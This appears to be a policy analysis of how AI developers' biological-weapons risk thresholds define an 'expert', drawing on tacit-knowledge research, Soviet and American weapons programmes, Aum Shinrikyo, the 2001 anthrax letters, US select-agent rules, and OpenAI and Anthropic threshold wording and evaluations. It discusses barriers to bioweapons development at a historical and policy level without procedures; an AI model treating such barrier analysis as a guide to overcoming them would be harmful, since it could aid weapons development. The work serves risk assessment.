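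These kinds of tacit knowledge can be hard to tell apart in practice. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire quality that Western laboratories could not match, and some Western scientists suspected them of inventing the numbers. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and demonstrated his method. He greased the thread that held the sapphire with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, retells the story in *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast. The trick can be explained in one sentence, so it was weak tacit knowledge. But the British scientists needed about another year of practice to match the Soviet results, which suggests that part of the skill was somatic.

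### Doing the work and talking about it

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans drew a related distinction between contributory and interactional expertise. Someone with contributory expertise can do the work of a field. Someone with interactional expertise cannot do the work but can talk about it fluently with the people who do, usually after spending a long time with them.

Suppose a woman has managed grants for virology research for twelve years. She visits laboratories, attends their meetings and can argue with a virologist about why an experiment failed, but she has never run one herself. A tester who interviewed her might well take her for an expert, but she would be a beginner at laboratory work, and OpenAI would probably class her as a novice.

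She is a hard case for a threshold because she already has much of the knowledge a chatbot supplies but lacks the hands-on skill it has most trouble supplying. She would get more out of the model than most beginners, since she knows what to ask and can spot a bad answer. She could also use it to direct other people's work. But if the obstacle is hands-on skill, neither she nor the model has it. If a developer counted her as an expert and found that the model helped her little, it would learn almost nothing about how much the model might help a working virologist.

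Written tests have a similar limit. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, counts the knowledge needed to fix failed experiments as a type of tacit knowledge that its questions cover. In Collins's terms this must be weak tacit knowledge, because it can be put into a question. Models now outscore virologists on SecureBio's questions about laboratory problems, which is good evidence that they have a lot of weak tacit knowledge but much poorer evidence that they can teach somebody the somatic kind.

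### Whether written instructions are enough

The claim that a lack of experience limits weapons work rests on several premises, which are open to different objections. The most basic is that written instructions leave out something essential. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued this for nuclear weapons, drawing on the history of the bomb's spread and designers' recollections. They concluded that if the designers stopped work and trained no successors, the bomb would in an important sense be uninvented. A country that wanted one later would have to reinvent some of the work rather than copy all of it.

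In a 1960s experiment, however, a weapons laboratory in California chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified sources, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes. They succeeded on paper, which weakens the idea that only people with experience of weapons can design one. But they did not have to build anything, and somatic and collective knowledge would probably matter most in building a weapon. All three had finished their doctorates, so a doctorate may be a better guide to expertise than years of practice, at least for design.

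It is hard to judge from nuclear history how much tacit knowledge matters, because a country that fails to build a bomb may have lacked something else. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis asks how essential tacit knowledge is and begins by listing many other things a country needs, including nuclear material, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large project. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the biological case is clearer. She regards knowledge as the main barrier there because much of the equipment has civilian uses and is sold openly.

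### Whether civilian skill carries over

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, technicians and managers. She concluded that skill in civilian biology does not transfer easily to weapons work. Her best example is a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s, whose staff came largely from the nearby university in Novosibirsk. Its director was a famous virologist and his colleagues were also leaders in virology, but none of them had worked on weapons. They took about five years to learn, even though experienced staff from another Soviet site trained them. The American programme had no such teachers at the start, and its veterans told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough.

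If this is right, it counts against defining an expert by a doctorate, and partly against defining one by laboratory experience, because the Novosibirsk virologists had plenty of both. She also told Hear This Idea that experience with one organism provides limited help with another. On her account, people differ mainly in where they start. An experienced civilian scientist starts far ahead of someone with no biology training but may still need years.

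The figures are less useful for predicting how long anyone would need today, because they are recollections, from decades later, of how long large state programmes took. A military programme also needs something that works reliably on a large scale, while a small group might settle for much less. In the Soviet case, at least, inexperience slowed the start but was not a permanent obstacle, since the programme eventually produced agents in enormous quantities, according to a newspaper report that Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, cite in their reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book.

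In the interviews, she asked veterans of both programmes whether a terrorist group could make a biological weapon, and they first said it would be easy. She then asked them to go through the work stage by stage. At each stage they thought of something else the group would have to know, and by the end they had changed their minds. This is what one would expect of people whose knowledge is tacit, since they would forget that they had it. But an interviewer who asks for difficulties will usually hear some, so the exercise does not show how serious each one is.

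### Whether skill can travel without people

The next premise is that people can pass on tacit knowledge only by working together. According to Eden and colleagues, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book describes long delays, repeated failures and high costs when the Soviet Union and the United States tried to move weapons work between sites and teams. The documents were easy enough to move, but the new site lacked the people who had made the work succeed at the old one, with their habits and unrecorded adjustments. The terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo also seems to have lost skill in this way when it moved its operations.

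*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan, similarly suggests that money, recipes, equipment and buildings are not enough to make bioweapons, because the work also requires skills that staff learn over their careers.

A smaller and better controlled example comes from civilian science. A young researcher from Belgium spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning a technique that is openly taught at universities. By the end he could do it there, but he failed when he tried it back in Belgium. His colleagues never found out exactly why, though they suspected a difference in the local water. Working beside experts had taught him to perform the technique only under the conditions in their laboratory.

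Bad management could also explain the Soviet failures. Eden and colleagues mention rigid central planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy, which led Soviet staff to focus on following the "correct" procedures and sometimes to fake results. A factory where staff follow procedures faithfully but lie about the results will perform badly even if nothing in the procedures is tacit. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would not regard this as a rival explanation, since she thinks management decides whether people share what they know. But because management could have caused the failures, nobody can use them to measure how much tacit knowledge alone contributed.

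Revill and Jefferson, who take tacit knowledge seriously, still argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of it. A background paper for the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, went further and claimed that online communities help people transfer tacit knowledge. A video, for example, can show how someone holds an instrument, which a written protocol rarely does. But a video can't correct the learner's grip, and a text chatbot can do so only if she can describe what she is doing wrong.

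### Whether better tools replace skill

The background paper also mentioned kits that let less skilled people do work that once required a lot of training. Supporters of synthetic biology, a field that aims to make living things easier to engineer, had already promised more than that. In 2009 two political scientists, Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, called the field a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". If the field succeeded, a scientist's years of practice would gradually stop mattering.

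Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, argue that a kit can replace only some weak tacit knowledge. Participants in a workshop they held pointed out that engineers build aircraft from standard parts, but that this does not let members of the public build an airliner. Standard parts can even create a need for new skills.

Jefferson and colleagues' best evidence comes from the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, in which teams of undergraduates use standardised biological parts, usually with a good deal of help from senior academics. They report that one student planned to do both computer modelling and laboratory work, but gave up on the laboratory after a few weeks because the project was too short to learn the basics. His team soon divided into people who could do the bench work and people who couldn't. Another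 observer watched teams repeat failed experiments because many of the standard parts did not work reliably.

These observations date from around 2009 to 2011, and the tools have improved since. In 2016 Eden asked whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument would survive the new gene-editing methods, and left the question open. *The WMDP Benchmark* notes that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make equipment and supplies easier to get. Outsourcing is the more serious objection to the premise, because a customer who pays a company to do the work does not need the skill. The company still needs it, and may ask what the work is for.

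### Whether one person can have enough of it

Even a very experienced scientist may not be able to complete every step of making a bioweapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that information and expertise do not guarantee success, which also depends on how a programme organises and manages its staff. Secrecy makes staff harder to organise and manage, because a group that hides its work from outsiders usually also hides parts of it from its own members.

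The distinction between personal and collective knowledge once mattered for policy. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley initially thought this sensible, but later concluded that it was fine where skill was mostly personal and that, in institutes where skill belonged to teams, the payments helped preserve the knowledge governments were worried about.

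OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "an expert", in the singular. If an important part of the knowledge is collective, no individual has it, and a model could help an expert working alone a great deal by standing in for missing colleagues. A chatbot can answer questions about engineering, statistics and microbiology, but it cannot reproduce what a team learns over several years about combining those subjects on one project. None of the studies of Soviet and American programmes could have tested how much of collective knowledge is breadth, which a model has, and how much is shared history, which it lacks.

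### Brent and McKelvey's challenge

Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the whole argument most directly, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND). They want safety assessments to stop presuming that weapons work requires tacit knowledge. They argue that what people call tacit knowledge consists of separate capabilities, and that a model can put guidance on each of them into words.

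They support this with the case of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who made explosives for his 2011 attack. He had no formal scientific training and learned from material he found online. They consider what he did more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding virology task and judged the models' instructions and guidance accurate.

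Breivik's case is good evidence that a person doesn't need a teacher or an institution. It is weaker evidence that a person can do without experience, because he gained experience by working alone. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the RAND paper, his notes show that he had to go beyond his instructions and repeatedly solve unexpected problems, which is roughly how Collins thinks people acquire somatic knowledge. His case also comes from chemistry, and a study of Aum Shinrikyo that Marris and colleagues discuss suggested that biological weapons demand more tacit knowledge than chemical ones. Polanyi and Collins would probably reject such a sharp contrast, since they thought all practical work depends on tacit knowledge.

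The conversations with models show only what the models can write, not what a person can do after reading it. By the RAND paper's definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone can express it in words. A model's fluent answer could therefore mean that the hard part was never tacit, or that the model described everything except the hard part. To find out which, someone would have to follow the instructions in a lab.

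Still, Brent and McKelvey have a strong case against assessments that rate the risk lower. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that the information public language models then provided did not meaningfully increase risk compared with the internet alone, and noted that an attack requires more than information. The first finding concerned older models, and the second point is not very reassuring if a model can also help with the other parts of an attack. Brent and McKelvey add that existing tests overlook help to "already-skilled individuals" as well as to beginners. This is a fair criticism of any test that measures only whether a beginner could finish a task.

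Later work has not settled whether models pass on practical skill. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, found that a model could write relevant step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures, though they wanted a more rigorous study of their automated grader. In February 2026, *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* left open whether AI lowers the practical barrier or merely makes the written parts of the work look deceptively easy. At a meeting on AI and biology reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some participants emphasised that general models spread knowledge and problem-solving to more people, while others thought specialised biological tools might raise the limit of what sophisticated actors can do. These are informed opinions rather than measurements. There is now good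 evidence that models have weak tacit knowledge, but the case that they can convey somatic or collective knowledge still rests mostly on argument.

### What this means for the definition

If experience is the barrier, a framework should define an expert by what the person has done. It would have to specify how long ago and for how long the person did the work, and also what kind of work it was, because skill with one organism or technique may not carry over to another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites research in which people needed several months to about a year of working side by side to acquire skills that nobody could put into words. OpenAI required more than a year of laboratory work from the 19 scientists who set one of its human scores, which is therefore about long enough to learn one difficult technique. Ouagrham-Gormley also tried to estimate how quickly people lose such skills, and found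 that the rate depends too much on their surroundings to give a general figure.

This definition would be harder for developers to apply than a doctorate requirement, but they could check it. An experienced scientist could watch a candidate perform a harmless procedure and, within an afternoon, tell a technician from a grants manager. Writing "tacit knowledge" into the framework would help less, because the concept is hard to pin down. Revill and Jefferson call it "somewhat slippery", and *Bioweapons proliferation*, a study of its use in policy, found existing versions of it insufficient for assessing threats.

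This definition also means that developers should test the expert on problems at the edge of her experience. A scientist who has run a procedure for fifteen years needs no help with it, so a test of her usual work would show little uplift even from an excellent model. The model can help her with knowledge from neighbouring fields, ideas for a new design or a quicker diagnosis of an unfamiliar fault. If Brent and McKelvey are right, however, a model can give a beginner much of this scientist's expertise, and the gap between the novice and expert thresholds is smaller than the frameworks assume.

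Her experience would also help her less the further the work moved from what she had done before. She could get suggestions from a model about what to try, but she would still have to practice the new techniques herself. The Novosibirsk virologists, for example, had years of experience in their field but still had to learn the part of the work that was specific to weapons.

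## The expert as a weapons-relevant specialist

If "expert" means a specialist in the steps particular to a weapon, the Novosibirsk virologists would not have counted as experts until about five years after they started, even though they already had doctorates and long laboratory experience. Similarly, a structural engineer who knows why a tower stands up would still have to learn how to demolish it without damaging the buildings around it.

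The clearest examples of weapons-relevant specialists are people who worked in a state weapons programme. Most of those known to have made biological weapons are now old, because an international treaty has banned such weapons since 1975 and the secret Soviet programme wound down in the early 1990s. Someone who was 30 in 1992 is 64 today. Biodefence scientists, who develop vaccines and detectors, are a larger group, and they may know a great deal about a threat without ever having tried to make a weapon. Weapons inspectors are harder to classify, because they may understand how a whole programme fits together but be unable to do any of the work.

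The phrase "CBRN-related advanced fields" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) could cover a biodefence scientist as easily as a university microbiologist. One of OpenAI's examples of what a model might add, "plans for distribution", fits the microbiologist better, because a weapons specialist is more likely to know about such plans already. But the phrase doesn't exclude weapons specialists, and "an expert", the wording OpenAI kept for the Critical risk level, is broader still.

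In its tests, OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages, from the idea to the release. A microbiologist's training mostly helps with the laboratory work in the middle, whereas a weapons specialist may also know about stages that no university course covers.

### Whom governments have counted as weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed, governments that wanted to pay its weapons scientists to do other work had to decide who counted as one. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which funds civilian research. The founders feared an exodus of people with "knowledge and experience in the development of weapons of mass destruction", according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996). The Arms Control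 Association's *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* adds that they worried especially about nuclear scientists.

This criterion concerns what a person has worked on and does not mention a degree. NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)* lists technicians alongside scientists and engineers in its description of the centre. A technician without a doctorate could therefore qualify if she had worked on weapons, but a famous virologist who had never done so would not.

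The criterion is clear but proved difficult to apply. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Christoff, 2001), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, estimated that 30,000 to 75,000 scientists had worked on such weapons in the Soviet Union. That range is wide, and it combines different kinds of weapon, so it doesn't show how many of these people were biologists.

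The State Department tried to concentrate on a smaller group by favouring projects that mostly employed "senior weapons scientists", whom it considered the greatest proliferation concern, according to GAO. But GAO found that the department did not know how many senior scientists there were or where they all worked, and that it had no access to those at critical institutes under the Russian defence ministry. The people who best fitted the definition were therefore among the hardest to find, and an AI company that wanted to recruit them as testers would have even less information about them.

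It was also hard to tell whether a "former" weapons scientist had stopped doing weapons work. The grants did not always pay for all of a scientist's time, and most recipients stayed at institutes that still did weapons work. According to a 1995 GAO report cited by the National Academies, some of them may have continued weapons research. Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) reported the more serious charge that a parallel programme at the US Energy Department had funded a younger generation of Russian weapons scientists, which would have helped replenish the group the programme was meant to disperse.

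ISTC's *Fact Sheets* describe the centre's original beneficiaries as former weapons scientists, but since the governments renewed the agreement in 2015, its mission has covered knowledge anywhere in the world that someone could apply to these weapons. Far more people have such knowledge than have ever worked on a weapon. The centre therefore moved from a definition close to "weapons specialist" to one closer to OpenAI's "related advanced fields". The broader definition is sensible for a body that wants to prevent misuse, but less useful for identifying a particular kind of expert.

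### Who may work with dangerous agents in the United States

American law deals with a different group, the people who may handle "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that the government believes could severely threaten people, animals or plants. Under eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, a person needs government approval after a security check and must have "appropriate education, training, and/or experience". The "and/or" means that appropriate experience can suffice without a doctorate, and the rule sets no minimum number of years. Approval lasts for at most three years.

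At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had this approval, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the system. That is several times the estimated number of people with recent American doctorates in virology, but a small fraction of those with recent doctorates in biology. They worked at 230 registered organisations, of which 119 had registered for "Tier 1" agents, those with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. (The label has nothing to do with OpenAI's tiers.)

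The 8,902 figure is not a count of weapons specialists. Under the law, anyone who could gain possession of an agent has access to it, whether or not they do research with it. Some of the agents harm only crops or livestock. The figure also leaves out people who have the knowledge but no longer need access, such as retired biodefence scientists. Approval is evidence that the government considers someone safe to work with a known agent, but it is weak evidence that the person could make a weapon from that agent, and weaker evidence that they could make one from a novel agent.

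| Official group | What puts someone in it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet weapons scientists | Past work on weapons of mass destruction | 30,000 to 75,000 |
| Senior Soviet weapons scientists | The same, plus seniority | State Department lacked a complete count |
| People approved for select agents | A security check and suitable education, training or experience | 8,902 at the end of 2024 |

None of these groups matches the expert in an expert-uplift threshold, but they suggest two workable definitions. A developer could define the expert by past work, as the ISTC did, or, as American law does, by permission to do certain work, which is much easier to check.

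### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. It had money, and it recruited graduates in science and medicine. The leader of the biological work had studied virology in graduate school, and the chemist who developed the chemical weapon had a master's degree. Neither is known to have finished a doctorate or to have worked on weapons before joining. The biological attempts caused no known deaths, but the chemical weapon killed about twenty people in two attacks, the second on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

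The chemical case shows that a well-funded group can make a known chemical weapon without starting with a weapons specialist. The chemist became a specialist by doing the work. He would have counted as a non-expert under Google DeepMind's 2024 definition even after he succeeded, which is a good argument against relying on degrees.

The biological case weakens the assumption that trained scientists could produce many known threats without help. If people with graduate training in virology do need help to produce them, a model that provides it could add more danger than OpenAI's current thresholds allow for.

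It is much harder to say why the biological work failed. The group may have lacked specialist knowledge, but it was also secretive, impatient and subject to its leader's whims, and a veteran of a state programme might have failed there too. The contrast between the two programmes is weak evidence that biological weapons are harder to make, because it depends heavily on two men, and the chemist may simply have been better at his job than the virologist was at his. Both programmes also pursued known threats, so we can't learn from either what a specialist would need to make a new one.

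### The 2001 anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence institute had acted alone. He had a doctorate and had spent about two decades at the institute, mostly working on vaccines. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case.

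The FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the investigation's science. In 2011 the council reported that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the material came from. The genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's account, but it linked the letters to the microbiologist's laboratory less conclusively than the Justice Department had claimed. The council did not judge whether he was guilty, and the FBI had also relied on other evidence.

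The council also found that it could draw no significant conclusions about the sender's skill, because nobody knew how the sender had prepared the material. So the scientific evidence does not show that the attack required a specialist, even if the FBI named the right man. People nevertheless often cite the letters as proof of what a specialist can do.

The suspect had a doctorate, laboratory experience and a career in biodefence. He therefore also fits all three meanings of "expert" in this debate, so his case cannot show which one mattered. It is more relevant to whether a respected scientist might do such a thing at all.

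### Whether reputation restrains experts

OpenAI's 2023 framework cited experts' reputations as one reason that helping them posed limited risk. This reason holds only if experts have more to lose from misuse than they could hope to gain, and expect somebody to notice it.

For most scientists, both are probably true. They have careers they care about, and they work among colleagues who would ask about unexplained experiments. The select agent programme also has an encouraging record. It reports no illness or death among the general public from work in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003, and in 2024 it received no reports of theft. Laboratories did report nine losses, but they recovered one and attributed the other eight to record-keeping.

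A good record over about 22 years does not rule out rare disasters. If no approved person carried out an attack in that time, a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of years) gives a 95% upper limit of about one attack every seven years. The true rate is probably far lower, but OpenAI associates Critical with millions of deaths, so even a very low rate would matter.

The American government does not rely on reputation alone. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* gives examples of insider threats, including someone with legitimate access who misuses it after "a significant life changing event", a scientist whom outsiders coerce into helping them, and an impostor who takes a research job to steal. In the first two cases, the person's reputation may be genuine but is no longer enough.

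The security check would probably miss all three. It is an electronic search of records, and in 2024 it barred 18 people, mostly because they were in the country unlawfully or had a serious criminal conviction. A respected scientist with a clean record would usually pass. HHS (2012), a US health department rule, therefore added an assessment before access to Tier 1 agents and continuing monitoring afterwards. The Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories to have staff report concerns about themselves and their colleagues.

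If the FBI was right that the microbiologist sent the anthrax letters, his colleagues' good opinion of him did not protect anyone. He had advised the investigators, and in 2003 he received a high civilian honour for his vaccine work. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists later reviewed his records and concluded that his history, which the vetting of the time had missed, should have disqualified him from a security clearance.

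The programmes for Soviet scientists started from almost the opposite premise to OpenAI's. Western governments paid the scientists because they thought expertise combined with poverty was dangerous. It is unclear how many would have sold their skills. The State Department had only anecdotal reports that officials from other countries had approached some of them, and GAO told Congress that it was hard to assess how the payments affected the scientists' motives. Both premises can be right, but only if a developer that relies on reputation also assumes something about the expert's circumstances.

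A model could also weaken the oversight that reputation depends on. A scientist who needs help outside her field normally has to ask someone, and that person may wonder why she wants to know. If a model can answer her question, she no longer has to reveal her interest to a colleague. The model's developer might notice her interest, but only if it monitors conversations well.

OpenAI dropped the remark about reputation when it removed the Medium level in 2025, but its list of possible safeguards includes a similar idea, "Trust-based Access", the claim that people who get access to a model will not use it to cause severe harm. The idea fits better there, because a threshold is supposed to measure what a model makes possible, and an expert's reputation doesn't change that. Reputation may affect how likely she is to misuse the model, which is what a safeguard is meant to address. OpenAI's decision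 to supply GPT-Rosalind-6 only to approved organisations is an example of trust-based access, though approving a drug company is not the same as vetting everyone who works there.

### Why nuclear expertise is different

For nuclear weapons, the distinction between a scientist and a specialist is largely a legal one. OpenAI says the basic facts of weapon design are public but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is "significant, and classified". A nuclear physicist at a university may know the relevant physics thoroughly but have no lawful way to learn the rest. The distinction is less clear in biology, where much of the relevant knowledge appears in ordinary journals.

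Although secrecy makes the specialist easier to define, it makes the model harder to test. Testers without a security clearance may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is right, while those with clearance could judge the answer but might not be allowed to publish the result or even explain it to the company. The three young physicists who designed a bomb from public sources in the 1960s had a similar problem, since only people with access to secret information could say how good their design was.

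OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it repeated this in its 2026 governance framework. It gave this as one reason for moving nuclear and radiological threats from its main categories to its list of research subjects. It also cited physical barriers, such as the need for fissile material, which a model cannot supply. If research shows that a model can meaningfully help, OpenAI plans to strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

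OpenAI's description of the nuclear risk does not mention an expert. The test is whether a model could enable or "significantly accelerate" the development of a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected", whoever the user is. This avoids having to define the specialist and reflects how much harder a nuclear programme is to hide than a biological one. But outsiders will find it even harder to check OpenAI's judgement here than in biology, because the people best able to assess the evidence are mostly bound by secrecy.

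## The expert as the standard the model is measured against

A developer can write "expert" into a threshold even if it does not think any expert will use the model, because an expert's work can be the standard the model is measured against. Suppose a company wants to know how good its translation software is. It could give the software to professional translators and measure how much more they get done, or give it to tourists and check whether their letters come out as well as a professional's would. In the second test, professionals don't use the software, but their work is still the standard.

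OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns an expert whom the model helps. For CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic has instead measured models against experts since May 2026. A model crosses CB-2 by doing the work of a specialist whom a team would otherwise have had to recruit.

### The evidence each role requires

To find out whether a model helps experts, a developer has to measure their uplift, so the result depends on which experts it recruits.

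A developer can often test whether a model equals an expert without involving human users, as SecureBio does in its Virology Capabilities Test. A developer can also give the model to people outside a speciality and have independent judges compare their work with that of specialists. Either way, the tasks have to be the ones specialists are valued for, because a model could outscore every surgeon on an anatomy exam and still judge poorly whether to operate.

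A stricter definition of "expert" also makes the threshold easier to reach when the expert is the user and harder to reach when the expert is the standard. Suppose a developer changes the meaning from anyone with a doctorate to one of the best people in the field. An expert user then needs less help from the model, so the model crosses the threshold sooner, provided the user could not have done the work alone. A model measured against the expert has more to match, so it crosses later.

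### How Anthropic's wording changed

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 31 March 2025 and introduced the threshold from which CB-2 developed. In its summary of the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) describes this earlier threshold as covering models that could substantially uplift the development capabilities of "moderately resourced state programs". The threshold was meant for programmes with expert teams, so the experts were the model's users. Uplift to a programme that already employs experts would naturally include making it faster.

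Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) no longer required the threat actor to be a state. A model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors". The people helped still included experts, as Anthropic gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example. The weapon had to be chemical or biological, with the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19.

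Version 3.3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 26 May 2026, made such experts the standard. To reach the threshold, a model now has to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons of this kind. Anthropic explains that, with the model, a well-resourced team could complete everything from design to deployment without the "one of a small number of world-leading specialists" it would otherwise have to recruit. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the latest known version, keeps this wording.

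Four footnotes make it more specific:

- The team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes.
- The "small number" of specialists might be in the hundreds.
- The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.
- The harm must be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

CB-2 therefore involves two groups that other frameworks might call experts. The recent PhDs would have met Google DeepMind's 2024 definition, but in CB-2 they are the people who need help, and the standard is well above their level. A group of a few hundred worldwide would exclude most people with a doctorate in virology. Anthropic doesn't say whether it means hundreds in total or in each relevant field, or how to recognise these experts.

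Defining experts by their scarcity has an advantage over defining them by degrees or years of practice, because scarcity can limit how many weapons programmes succeed. If only a few hundred people can do a necessary task, and most of them would refuse to help, a model that could do it would remove that limit. The practical disadvantage is that a developer has to identify these people and persuade some of them to take part before it can compare its model with them.

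The definition also depends on the claim that scarce expertise is the main barrier to novel weapons. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that much of the necessary knowledge is held collectively by teams, a model could make a weapons programme more likely to succeed by improving its organisation or troubleshooting, without replacing any individual expert.

### Whether version 3.3 only clarified the threshold

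Anthropic called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published two days after version 3.3. But it wrote in the policy's changelog that the update "revises" the threshold to follow the threat more closely.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* that "revision" was the right word. He argued that only replacing world-leading specialists now counts, so helping an attacker in any other way no longer does. He considered the new threshold strictly harder to cross and the change a weakening of the policy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of a report Anthropic published in August, he made a similar complaint about the narrower wording.

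A model could greatly help a team of experts without replacing any of them. For example, a team that already employs one of the world's leading specialists might use the model to finish in one year instead of five and to try many more designs, but the project would still collapse if the specialist left. This model would have crossed the threshold in version 3.0 because it significantly helps an expert-backed team, but it would not cross the current one because the team still needs its specialist.

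A model could be no use to the specialist but able to do her job for a team of recent graduates who have nobody like her. Such a model crosses the current threshold. It would also have crossed the old one if the harm could far exceed that of COVID-19, because Anthropic gave expert-backed teams only as an example of who a model might help. If the harm could be about as bad as that of COVID-19 but no worse, the model crosses only the current threshold.

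| What the model does | Possible harm | Version 3.0 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatly helps a team that has its specialist | Far beyond COVID-19 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Replaces the specialist a team lacks | Far beyond COVID-19 | Crossed | Crossed |
| Replaces the specialist a team lacks | Comparable to COVID-19 | Not crossed | Crossed |

Mowshowitz is therefore right that this was a revision, but "strictly harder" goes too far, because Anthropic raised the requirement for what the model must do while lowering the one for how much harm must be possible. For the models of 2026, the first change probably matters more, because it affects the kind of help they are best at giving.

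To support its description, Anthropic said that its earlier reasons for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. That is probably true, but it would also be true if the new threshold were harder to cross. To show that the two are equivalent, Anthropic would also have to argue that any model above the old threshold would be above the new one, but the model that helps only a complete team is a counterexample.

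Better support comes from how Anthropic had applied the old wording. It had judged an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be below the threshold because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and telling promising hypotheses from poor ones. A team would want a leading specialist to be good at all three. Anthropic may therefore have been comparing models with specialists already. If so, version 3.3 brought the rule into line with Anthropic's practice, but anyone who had relied on the published rule would still have expected a different standard.

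Whether the narrower rule is a good one depends partly on how many teams lack a specialist. Suppose five secret teams each have a specialist and a 2% chance of success, and another 20 have no specialist and no chance. A model that raises each of the first five teams' chances to 10% adds 0.4 expected successes (5 × 0.08). A model that replaces the missing specialist and gives each of the other 20 teams a 2% chance also adds 0.4 (20 × 0.02). In this invented example, both models add the same amount of danger, but only the second crosses CB-2.

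Anthropic could reply that far more teams lack a specialist than have one, and that those with one are mostly states, which other governments can watch and deter. This is a reasonable argument for prioritizing substitution, but a weaker one for excluding everything else.

In the same policy, Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be crossed in two ways. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also consider it crossed if automation appears to have caused a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, even if the model could not replace the staff. CB-2 has no such alternative. This may be because Anthropic can observe the pace of its own research but not that of a secret weapons programme, although it could still run trials on harmless problems.

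### How Anthropic applied CB-2 in 2026

Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.8 below CB-2 in May mainly because the model was weaker overall than Mythos Preview, which was already below that threshold. For the same reason, it ran only automated tests and did no new work with human experts. It concluded that the model gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but it was uncertain how much the model might accelerate people who already had the expertise. That uncertainty could have determined the model's placement under version 3.0, but it has no direct bearing on the threshold under version 3.3. Anthropic reached almost the same conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5, which it considered less capable than its best model.

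One test of Opus 4.8 shows how hard it is to measure a model against the best people in a field. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, had given a problem in biological sequence design to 57 people from the top of the American job market for biologists who use machine learning. The participants had two to three hours to predict how well sequences would work and then design better ones. Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 two hours and ran it eight times. Anthropic set one benchmark at the 75th percentile of the human scores and another at the best human score.

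On average, the model's predictions beat the 90th-percentile human score, but its designs did not reach the 75th percentile. Anthropic regards success on this test as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences. The human scores came from 57 strong job candidates, few, if any, of whom would be among the world's few hundred leading specialists. They also had only an afternoon, whereas a specialist on a real project would have months. For its other automated test of novel design, Anthropic had no human scores and compared the model with existing software.

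Mythos 5 was harder to judge because it was more capable than any earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, that without its safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

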